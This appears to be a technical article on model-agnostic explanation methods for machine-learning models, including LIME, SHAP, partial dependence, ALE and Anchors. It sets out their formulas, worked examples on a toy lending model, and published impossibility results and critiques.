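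The random sampling in the first step adds some noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists it among the sources of uncertainty in LIME, because a second run draws different variants and may produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, since distant variants get little weight. They were more concerned about behaviour that the on-off variants cannot reveal. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, hiding patches of a photograph will never show that the tone is responsible. They also warned that if the model curves sharply even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. To address this, they proposed measuring how well g fits the variants and showing the user the result.

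### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to a problem in game theory, which is how to divide a shared cost or gain fairly among the players who produced it. In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is what they share. The method needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, meaning the model's output when only the features in S are known. A feature's marginal contribution is the amount by which v rises when that feature joins the set. Its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over every order in which the features could join:

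φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets S of features that leave out feature i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For the two-feature model, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are fixed at their values and the others vary. With neither feature fixed, the average is 0. With only x1 fixed at 1, the output is 4 or −2 with equal chance, so the average is 1, and the same holds for x2. With both fixed, the output is 4.

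| Order of joining | Contribution of x1 | Contribution of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 3 |
| x2, then x1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 2, and the two values sum to the output of 4. The table does not show the drop of 6 from flipping x1. When x1 joins last, it adds 3, half the effect of a flip, because an absent x1 counts as a mixture of 1 and −1. The method then averages that 3 with the 1 from the other order. A user who took "x1: 2" to mean that the output would fall by 2 without x1 would expect an output of 2 after the flip, but the model outputs −2.

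SHAP is the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed for machine-learning models. They defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features. An exact calculation needs v for every set, and 20 features have more than a million sets. Their model-agnostic shortcut, Kernel SHAP, queries the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does, but with different weights:

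π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the line to match v on both. In the example, the line must give 0 when both features are absent and 4 when both are present. The two sets with one feature have equal weights, so each feature gets 2. The line is wrong for those two sets because it gives 2 when v is 1.

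LIME and SHAP both fit a linear model to a function that may not be linear, but they weight errors differently. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these weightings and conclude that none is better than the others a priori. They use an example to show what any linear summary loses. Someone who believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings would accept that it is a spider only if told that it has eight legs and no wings. It is unclear whether the belief depends on the legs, on the wings, or weakly on both, and a single number for each feature cannot represent this dependence.

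### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction. A partial dependence plot, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced, shows how a feature affects the model's output on average over all the data. To draw one for the debt ratio, the bank takes its past applicants, sets everyone's debt ratio to 10 per cent, and averages the model's scores. It repeats this for 11 per cent, 12 per cent and so on, and joins the averages into a curve:

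PD(x1) = (1/n) · Σ f(x1, other features of applicant i)

In the two-feature model, the curve for x1 is at 1 when x1 = 1 and at −1 when x1 = −1, which suggests that changing x1 from 1 to −1 lowers the output by 2. This is only the average change. The output falls by 6 for half of the inputs and rises by 2 for the other half, so it never falls by exactly 2. Analysts can avoid the averaging by drawing a separate curve for each applicant, known as an individual conditional expectation plot. The curve for (1, 1) would show the fall of 6.

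Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative that moves each applicant only a short distance. The bank cuts the range of debt ratios into K intervals, each with about the same number of applicants. It takes the applicants in one interval, moves each of them from the lower edge to the upper edge with everything else unchanged, and averages the change in score. The curve at x is the running total of these averages:

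ALE(x) = Σ over intervals up to x of (1/nₖ) · Σ [f(zₖ, others) − f(zₖ₋₁, others)] − constant

Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k, the inner sum covers the nₖ applicants inside it, and the constant shifts the curve so that it averages zero.

In the two-feature model, the only step is from −1 to 1. It raises the output by 6 for half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 for the rest, an average rise of 2. The ALE curve therefore matches the partial dependence curve, as expected when features are independent. ALE also needs only two queries per applicant, while partial dependence needs one per applicant for every point on the curve, so a 50-point curve takes 25 times as many queries with partial dependence.

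Apley warns against interpreting the one-feature curves on their own when interactions are strong. Both methods can also plot two features at once, which would show the 2·x1·x2 term, but someone has to know which pair to plot, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features.

### Anchors

Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) pointed out in *Anchors* that a user can't tell how far from the original input a linear explanation still applies, a problem they call "unclear coverage". For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A user who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would predict the model's output wrongly. The value of −8 at (−1, −1) is the same kind of mistake.

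An anchor is a rule that holds for the input and almost settles the model's answer, whatever the other features are. It has two measures:

- precision: the probability that the model gives the same answer on a perturbed input that satisfies the rule
- coverage: the probability that a perturbed input satisfies the rule

The aim is to find the rule with the widest coverage among those that are at least, say, 95 per cent precise. The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each possible condition. It queries the model on perturbed inputs that satisfy each candidate rule, uses more queries on candidates that are hard to separate, and keeps the most precise one. It adds conditions in this way until the rule is precise enough. Computing coverage takes a lot of computation, so the default software looks for the shortest rule instead, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports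 for text. Short rules usually cover more.

Anchors suit categories better than numbers, so let the two-feature model return "yes" when its output is above zero and "no" otherwise. For the input (−1, 1), the answer is "no" and the anchor is x1 = −1. This rule is always right and covers half of all inputs. For (1, 1), the answer is "yes", but x1 = 1 alone gives that answer only half the time, so the anchor has to be "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". Unlike the LIME line, this anchor cannot mislead the user, but it covers only the input they already know about and doesn't help them predict any other.

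On real loan data the rules can be much broader. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts which Lending Club loans will go bad. Under one anchor, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. The anchor for a good loan combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. A loan officer could apply either rule without arithmetic, and when neither applies, she knows she has no explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues expect rules to be longer for borderline cases, which are where an officer most needs help.

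### The case for one method everywhere

The third claim is correct that a model-agnostic method does not reduce performance, because the method leaves the model unchanged. This advantage matters more now that tabular foundation models lead the rankings than it did in 2016, when the choice was often between a simple model and a slightly better tree ensemble. The weights of a tabular foundation model contain no lending rule, so testing how its output changes with its input is one of the few ways to study it.

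Ribeiro and colleagues add several practical reasons for separating the explanation from the model. One is that it makes switching models easier. A bank that relies on an interpretable model has to retrain its staff to read a new form of explanation when it adopts a better model. With LIME or SHAP, a bank that installed boosted trees in 2025 could replace them with a foundation model in 2026, and its officers would still read the same bar charts.

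Using one general method also makes different types of model easier to compare. A rule list and a decision tree are hard to compare with each other, even though a person can read both, and hard to compare with a neural network. A general method describes all three in the same form, which can reveal problems that are not visible in accuracy figures. In the LIME paper, a text classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Anyone could see that a classifier relying on such words would fail on text from elsewhere, and the same display would have exposed the problem in any other type of model.

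The explanation can also use different features from the model. If the model receives each word as a list of several hundred numbers, a linear model on those numbers would be unreadable, but LIME can still give its explanation in terms of the words themselves.

These are good reasons to use some model-agnostic method. They do not favour any particular one, and an organisation that wants a single method everywhere needs a reason to pick it. Lundberg and Lee's theorem appears to supply the reason. They consider every method that explains a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature, a class that includes LIME and five other methods. They then ask for three properties:

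- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output for the input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, then its attribution does not fall.

These are modest demands. An officer would be right to distrust a breakdown of a 31 per cent risk if its parts added up to 25, or if late payments counted for less after the bank had made the model stricter about them. Yet the LIME fit with equal weights fails the first demand, because it gives 2 where the model outputs 4. According to the theorem, exactly one method in the class meets all three demands, and its attributions are the Shapley values. Anyone who accepts the three properties would therefore have to choose that method from the class for every model.

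The theorem needs one more condition, symmetry, which requires that two features that contribute equally in every set get equal attributions. The earlier result it builds on included symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee believed that their other properties made it redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gave a counterexample, which also works for the two-feature model. If x1 always joins first and each feature is credited with what it adds, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 3. These attributions add up to 4 and satisfy consistency, but they are not the Shapley values. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a mathematics thesis at the University of Amsterdam, confirmed the gap and proved the theorem with symmetry included. Few people would object to symmetry, so adding it does little to weaken the case for Shapley values.

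### What stands in for an absent feature

A more serious objection concerns v(S), which the theorem takes as given. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their uniqueness result assumes a fixed rule for turning "present" and "absent" features into an input the model can score. A credit model cannot score a file without a salary in it. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that an analyst who wants to know how much the salary matters therefore has to compare it with some other salary, and that it is unclear which. The inputs that supply these stand-in values form the reference distribution, which papers often call the baseline.

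The two-feature model shows how much depends on it. The earlier calculation averaged over all four possible inputs. An analyst could instead take each absent value from one fixed input:

| Reference input | Output there | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values for the same prediction and has the properties in the theorem. The original answer of 2 for x1 is the average of 6, 0, 2 and 0. The first row contains the answer to the user's question, because its reference differs from the input only in x1. But an officer who knew to choose that reference could instead have changed that one entry, resubmitted the file and read the new score.

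Sundararajan and Najmi trace at least half a dozen such choices through the literature and argue that the differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little harsh, because the theorem still rules out many attributions once someone has fixed the reference. But it gives no basis for choosing the reference, so it cannot establish a single method for every purpose. In images, the choice changes which features appear to matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that grey pixels appear to have no influence when the reference is a grey picture. Using a blurred copy instead makes colour appear not to matter.

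Dependence on the reference can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused applicant may want to hear only about things he can change. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets an attribution of zero, and the other features account for the whole difference in score. They concede that someone has to choose the reference and understand its consequences, and that often no choice is clearly best.

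An explanation also depends on which of the model's outputs it explains. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final decision. They found disagreements about which feature matters most and even about whether a feature counts for or against. The additive credit model described earlier shows a mild disagreement. Its terms are 0.7 for debt ratio, 0.4 for late payments and −0.3 for accounts in good standing. If the reference is an applicant for whom all three terms are zero, these are also the Shapley values of the log-odds, so debt counts 1.75 times as much as late payments. The decision to refuse is 1 above the 25 per cent limit and 0 below it. For the same applicant, its Shapley values are 0.83 for debt, 0.33 for late payments and −0.17 for good accounts, so debt counts 2.5 times as much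 as late payments.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They also cite impossibility theorems that limit what a user can learn from any attribution, even when the assumptions are known. LIME and SHAP are model-agnostic in the sense that they need no knowledge of the model, but they do require decisions about the data and the question being asked. A bank that compares two models by their SHAP values has to make those decisions the same way for both.

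### Inputs that could not occur

All five methods query the model on artificial inputs, and when features are correlated, many of these inputs don't resemble any real person. Suppose the bank draws a partial dependence plot for length of credit history. To find the curve's height at 30 years, it gives every past applicant a 30-year history, including those aged 24. The training data contains no 24-year-olds with such a history, so the model's scores for them depend on how the learning algorithm happened to extrapolate. The plot averages these scores with the rest.

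SHAP has the same problem when the software samples values for the absent features independently of the present ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with expected values that account for correlations between features, but Kernel SHAP usually assumes that features are independent to keep the calculation practical. For tabular data, Anchors keeps the rule's conditions fixed and copies the other values from a real record, and the copied values may not fit those conditions.

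Apley compared partial dependence and ALE curves on artificial data where the true effects were known. He drew 200 points with two nearly equal features, so that low values of one never occurred with high values of the other, and set the outcome to x1 + x2². A decision tree with 100 leaves fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of x1, because the average there included combinations of low x1 and high x2, where the tree had no data and overestimated badly. The ALE curves stayed close to the true effects, a line for x1 and a parabola for x2.

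He then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 fresh samples. They predicted about as well as the noise allowed, with an R² of around 0.97, but on many of the samples their partial dependence curves were still too inaccurate to be useful. High performance therefore doesn't guarantee accurate curves, because it is measured on inputs that do occur. A developer can even hide a biased rule from LIME and SHAP by making the model behave differently on artificial inputs.

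Unrealistic inputs can be useful. To explain why an image network predicted "beagle", Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and pasted other pictures over the rest. The network still predicted "beagle" when the animal was underwater or had a human body. They call these images bizarre, but the images show that the network can identify a beagle without its legs. Knowing this may help someone debug a model, but it mostly doesn't help an officer who has to predict the next real applicant's score.

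ALE reduces the problem by changing each applicant's feature value only as far as the edges of the interval it falls in. This works for a quantity like the debt ratio, but a feature with only two values can't be changed by a small amount.

For Shapley values, the alternative is to average only over real records that share the known values. This conditional version avoids impossible applicants but gives credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, so only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur, and the model is 2 + 2·x1, which does not use x2. At (1, 1) the model outputs 4, and its average output is 2. The version that ignores correlations gives 2 to x1 and 0 to x2, while the conditional version gives 1 to each, because anyone who knows x2 also knows x1.

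Sundararajan and Najmi found this in practice with a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes in 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, yet the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. The method was also unstable: when they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients shared a value for any feature, all ten features got identical attributions. Smoothing the data helped, but the attributions changed with the amount of smoothing, and there was no clear way to choose that amount.

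In lending, the difference could determine the outcome of a discrimination complaint. If a model ignores an applicant's sex but uses income, which is correlated with sex, the conditional method may attribute part of the score to sex. The other method would attribute none of it to sex, but its calculation relies partly on scores for made-up applicants.

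## Mathematical limits on what one explanation can tell a user

Since 2022, several groups have proved strict limits on how well the loan officer can predict a complex model in general from a LIME or SHAP explanation. Being able to do so would justify the trouble of making the choices these methods require. The theorems assume that the software computes every attribution exactly, so better sampling won't remove the limits. How much the limits matter depends on what the officer wants to predict and what she already knows about the model.

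### No explanation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that six other popular methods work in much the same way as LIME and Kernel SHAP. Each of the eight picks a neighbourhood Z of altered inputs around the input x₀, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a simple model g is from the black box f. It then returns the g with the smallest average loss:

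g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g) over Z

Here G is the class of simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. The methods differ only in their neighbourhood and loss.

| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What g has to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Features switched on or off, with more weight near the original | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Features switched on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
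| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Changes in output |
| C-LIME | The original plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | The original plus random noise | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | The original plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Points on a straight line from zero to the original | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Points on that line very close to the original | Slopes |

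The four methods that match slopes normally need access to the model's gradients, so they are not model-agnostic.

From this common form, Han and colleagues derive what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the largest error, over all possible inputs, of the simple model whose largest error is smallest:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [max over x of ℓ(f, g, x)]

According to the theorem, however accurate any explanation g* is in its own neighbourhood, x₀ has another neighbourhood in which the largest error of g* is at least d(f, G).

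The proof constructs that neighbourhood by finding the input, among all possible inputs, where g* is furthest from the model, and drawing a straight line to it from x₀. This line contains the worst error that g* makes anywhere, which is at least d(f, G) because no simple model has a smaller worst error. The argument works for any loss and any class of simple models, so replacing the linear model with a short decision tree would not avoid the limit.

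Every linear explanation of the two-feature model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 is off by at least 2 on one of the four inputs, and the narrow LIME fit was off by 8.

The theorem rules out an explanation that is best for every question, but a bank that knows its question can still look for a good one. Once the officer has fixed the neighbourhood she cares about, the g that minimises the loss there is a best explanation for it. The bad neighbourhood may include an applicant the bank will never see, such as a 24-year-old with a 30-year credit history. If the model itself belongs to the simple class, d(f, G) is zero and the limit disappears, because a linear explanation of a linear model can be right everywhere.

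Even for a linear model, the officer needs to know which method produced her numbers. Suppose each point of debt ratio adds 0.4 points to the risk, and the applicant's ratio is 45. Han and colleagues show that Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME would return the weight, 0.4. The other five methods, with zero as the reference, would return the weight times the value, 18. If she took 18 for the effect of one more point of debt ratio, she would overestimate that effect by a factor of 45.

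The choice of neighbourhood also affects comparisons between methods, so an evaluator can decide which method does best by choosing how to perturb the inputs. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on World Health Organization data to predict life expectancy from 20 features, and explained its outputs for 100 test points. They then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, since these should hardly affect the output if the method is good. When they replaced these features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion and the two methods that use the line from zero did best. When they added a little noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

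### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Fixing the neighbourhood doesn't help if the method answers a different question. Suppose the officer asks only whether a slightly higher debt ratio would raise or lower this applicant's estimated risk. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that later appeared in *PNAS*, studied whether an attribution can answer local questions like this one. They considered all methods with two properties:

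- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the reference distribution.
- Linearity: if the model is additive, each feature's attribution is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Completeness is Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, with the average output as the constant. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that a method needs that constant. If a model outputs 5 for everybody, no feature has any effect and each should get zero, but without a constant the zeros would have to add up to 5.

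SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. For an additive model, the properties determine the attributions completely. Feature j gets

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference distribution

This formula compares the output at this input with outputs elsewhere, while the officer's question is about the slope at this input. The attribution and the slope can have opposite signs even in a model with one feature. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the input be x = 1, and let the reference distribution contain 30 per cent of people at 1, 30 per cent at −1 and 40 per cent at 0. Its mean is 0 and its mean square is 0.6, so the average output is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. The output at x = 1 is 0, so the attribution is −0.6. But the slope, 2x − 1, is +1 at this input. The attribution is negative only because the model gives a high output of 2 to the people at −1.

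Now compare a different model, 0.6 − 0.6x, with the same input and the same reference distribution.

| | x² − x | 0.6 − 0.6x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output at x = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Attribution | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Output at x = 1.1 | 0.11 | −0.06 |

An officer who knew the output, the average and the attribution would have the same numbers for both models, but a small increase in x raises one model's output and lowers the other's.

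Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. They fix the model's behaviour near x, then add a straight segment to the curve outside that neighbourhood. Changing the segment's slope changes the model's average output but not its behaviour near x, so for any attribution, some slope will produce it.

They state the consequence as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative is that it falls. The officer sees only the attribution φ and rejects the null with probability h(φ), where h is any rule at all, including a random one. Specificity is her chance of keeping the null when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each measured on the model that is hardest for her. If she ignored the attribution and tossed a coin, both would be 0.5. If she always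 rejected, sensitivity would be 1 and specificity 0. For every complete and linear method, and every rule h, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so she can't be sure of doing better than by guessing.

The proof takes a rising model and a falling model and tilts their outer pieces until both have an attribution of zero. The officer sees zero for both models, so she rejects with the same probability, h(0). Her specificity is then at most 1 − h(0) and her sensitivity at most h(0), so they add up to at most 1.

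The theorem assumes that some of the reference distribution lies outside the neighbourhood, which is nearly always true, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain these bent curves. This includes neural networks built from piecewise linear units, but not linear models. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's attributions are not complete. It also does not cover the conditional version of SHAP, which averages over realistic records, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for that method.

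More basically, the result concerns the worst case. The officer will fail on some pair of models, but the bank's model may look like neither of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider an average case, in which the model is a·x² − x (or uses a higher power) and a comes from a standard normal distribution. In the quadratic case, with the reference distribution above, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs disagree when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for about 30 per cent of the models. The theorem itself does not apply to these curves because they are too simple.

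### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the ordinary way on real data, because models used in practice are not drawn from a normal distribution. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and abalone age) and three standard image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples per network.

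In the recourse task, they moved one feature up and down by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded which direction gave the higher average output. They then tried to predict that direction by checking whether the attribution was above a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, they recorded whether moving the feature changed the output by more than it did in 80 per cent of comparison cases, and tried to predict this from the attribution's size. They repeated both tasks with 40 thresholds.

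SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on images.

The rule for reading the attributions accounts for some of SHAP's poor results. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. An applicant with a below-average debt ratio therefore gets a negative attribution from a positive weight. A user who takes a negative attribution to mean that raising the feature lowers the output will be wrong about roughly half of all applicants, although dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its average would recover the weight exactly. The results for Integrated Gradients fit this explanation. It generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference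 than with the average, and no value lies below the minimum, so the sign can't flip for this reason.

The experiment is defensible because people do read attributions this way, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that does. The theorem is also unaffected, because it covers every rule, including division. But a better rule might have given SHAP a better score on tabular data, where the networks may have been fairly simple. The image results are also hard to apply to ordinary use because each feature was a single pixel, and few people who look at a highlighted region of an X-ray want to know what would happen if one pixel became slightly brighter.

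### What the user already knows about the model

An attribution reveals a great deal about a linear model but may reveal nothing about a rich one, so its value depends on what the user already knows about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) defines an informative explanation in these terms. Suppose the officer knows that the bank's model belongs to some class, and she sees its output for one applicant. Many models in the class would have given that output, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. It is informative if this also rules out some pattern of outputs that was previously possible on a random sample of other applicants. Otherwise, she has learned nothing certain about the model's outputs for those applicants.

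They apply the definition to several methods, including counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different decision, such as the same file with a debt ratio of 30 per cent.

| Explanation | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP values | Uninformative | Informative |
| Anchor with less than 100 per cent precision | Uninformative | Informative |
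| Anchor with 100 per cent precision | Informative | Informative |
| Some counterfactual | Uninformative | Informative |
| The closest possible counterfactual | Informative | Informative |

The SHAP result holds for the version of SHAP that ignores correlations between features. In this version, a SHAP value depends on the average output and on the outputs for artificial applicants who share at least one value with the applicant being explained. A deep enough tree can put each of the other real applicants in a tiny leaf that contains none of these artificial ones. The outputs in those leaves can then change without affecting the SHAP values, as long as the rest of the tree offsets any change in the average.

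SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if their curves can be trees of any depth. For these models, the SHAP value of the debt ratio is the height of its curve at 45 per cent, relative to the average. If the curve can jump anywhere, the officer cannot use that height to infer the height at 44 per cent. An explainable boosting machine avoids this problem by showing the officer the whole curve.

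A perfect anchor and a closest counterfactual remain informative because each describes a region. If the nearest applicant with a different decision is some distance away, everyone closer gets the same decision as the original applicant. However, the usual software finds counterfactuals by a rough search and may miss a closer one.

Explaining more applicants doesn't help either, because Günther and colleagues prove that the uninformative methods stay uninformative after any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). They propose telling the user something about the model's complexity along with the explanation. A bank could do this easily for a single shallow tree, but it would be harder for boosted trees, because hundreds of shallow trees added together can behave like one very deep tree. Some kinds of simplicity also don't help. Bilodeau and colleagues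 point out that their theorem still holds when there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

But "uninformative" has a strict meaning here. An explanation is informative only if it lets the user rule something out with certainty, which prediction rarely requires. Suppose the model gives the same decision for 95 per cent of the applicants an anchor covers. The anchor is uninformative about deep trees, because any finite sample of applicants might consist entirely of exceptions. Yet an officer who applied the rule to new applicants like those it was measured on would be right about 95 times in 100. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave conclusions that hold with high probability to later work. Their results are therefore a bigger problem for a court that needs a guarantee than for an officer who only has to be right most of the time.

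### Rankings that change after retraining

Banks retrain their models, and an officer who has learned which features matter may have to start again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be

- faithful, meaning that it follows the order of importance in the model at hand,
- stable, meaning that it stays the same when the bank retrains with a different random seed, and
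- complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

("Complete" has nothing to do with sums here. The paper's introduction describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

The proof takes a few lines, and Caraker and colleagues checked it in the proof language Lean. If income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, some equally good models rely more on income and others more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for some models and debt ratio first for others, but a stable ranking has to give the same order for all of them. A complete ranking can't avoid this conflict by leaving the two features tied.

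One study found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In its credit example, retraining the model 20 times on the same data could make income the main factor about half the time and debt ratio the other half. The reason the bank gives a refused applicant would then depend on a random seed.

Their remedy is to average the attributions over 25 or more retrained models and report ties where the order is unclear. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which features matter in lending. It is less useful to the officer, because she has to predict the one model she uses, and the average may not describe any of the 25. The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of that one model, but it implies that what she learns from the ranking may no longer hold after the next update.

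### Credit for features that make no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva began a separate line of criticism based on logic. Its main claim, set out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), is that exact Shapley values can give no credit to features that matter for a prediction and some credit to features that don't.

The charge depends on what "matter" means. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

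Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features, each 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation starts from the average output, 0.75. Fixing x1 first raises the average to 1, so x1 contributes 0.25. Fixing x2 first raises the average to 1.25, and fixing x1 next lowers it to 1, so x1 contributes −0.25. The two contributions average to 0, which is the Shapley value of x1. The feature x2 contributes 0.5 when fixed first and 0 when fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

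A user who relied on these numbers would wrongly predict the effect of changing either feature alone. She would expect changing x2 to affect the output, but the output would stay at 1. She would expect changing x1 to have no effect, but the output would rise to 1.5.

Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same fault, including one whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so binary features are not the cause. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) contains a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that yes-or-no functions with this fault exist for every number of features from four upwards.

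The obvious reply is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. In the example, the Shapley values correctly account for the difference between this output and the average, which is 0.25. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply because a feature can receive the largest value while playing no part in any explanation or in any minimal change that would alter the prediction. That is a good answer to people who use Shapley values to find out what would change a prediction, but a weaker one to those who only want to divide up a difference from the average.

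Relevance isn't a perfect guide to prediction either. Suppose the user wants to know the output after x1 changes to 0. The output is 1.5 if x2 is 1 and −0.5 if x2 is 0, so she needs the supposedly irrelevant feature when both might change. Relevance also doesn't depend on probability, so a feature counts as relevant even if it matters only in a combination of values that almost never occurs.

The critics have since proposed a fix that keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S), the value of a set of features. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) compares several replacements. Létoffé and colleagues use the one that sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, every set that contains x1 is worth 1 and every other set is worth 0, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that computing these scores requires only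 a way to decide whether a set is sufficient.

Even that is hard for a complex black box. The critics' program, nuSHAP, therefore checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. This makes it model-agnostic, but an input outside the sample could overturn the result. Its running time is practical, averaging 49 seconds for an image of a handwritten digit, compared with 281 for SHAP, although SHAP was faster on some small tables.

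Létoffé and colleagues compared the two programs' rankings on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top three features. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data, mostly below 0.2 for boosted trees, and zero for the digits. A low overlap shows that SHAP is wrong only if relevance is the right standard for judging it.

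The officer also needs to know whether changing x1 would raise or lower the output, and by how much, but the corrected scores would only show her that x1 matters.

### Asking the model directly

If the officer knows exactly what she wants to find out, she may not need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on the changed inputs instead. With one query, she can find out exactly what the model would predict at a debt ratio of 30 per cent.

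A question about a whole range takes more queries and an assumption about the model. Suppose she wants to know whether raising a feature by anything up to δ can change the output by ε or more, or has no effect at all. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of the feature, then n random queries give a specificity of 1 and

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 92 per cent after five queries. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee a better result than guessing on the same question, even with the same limit on how fast the output changes.

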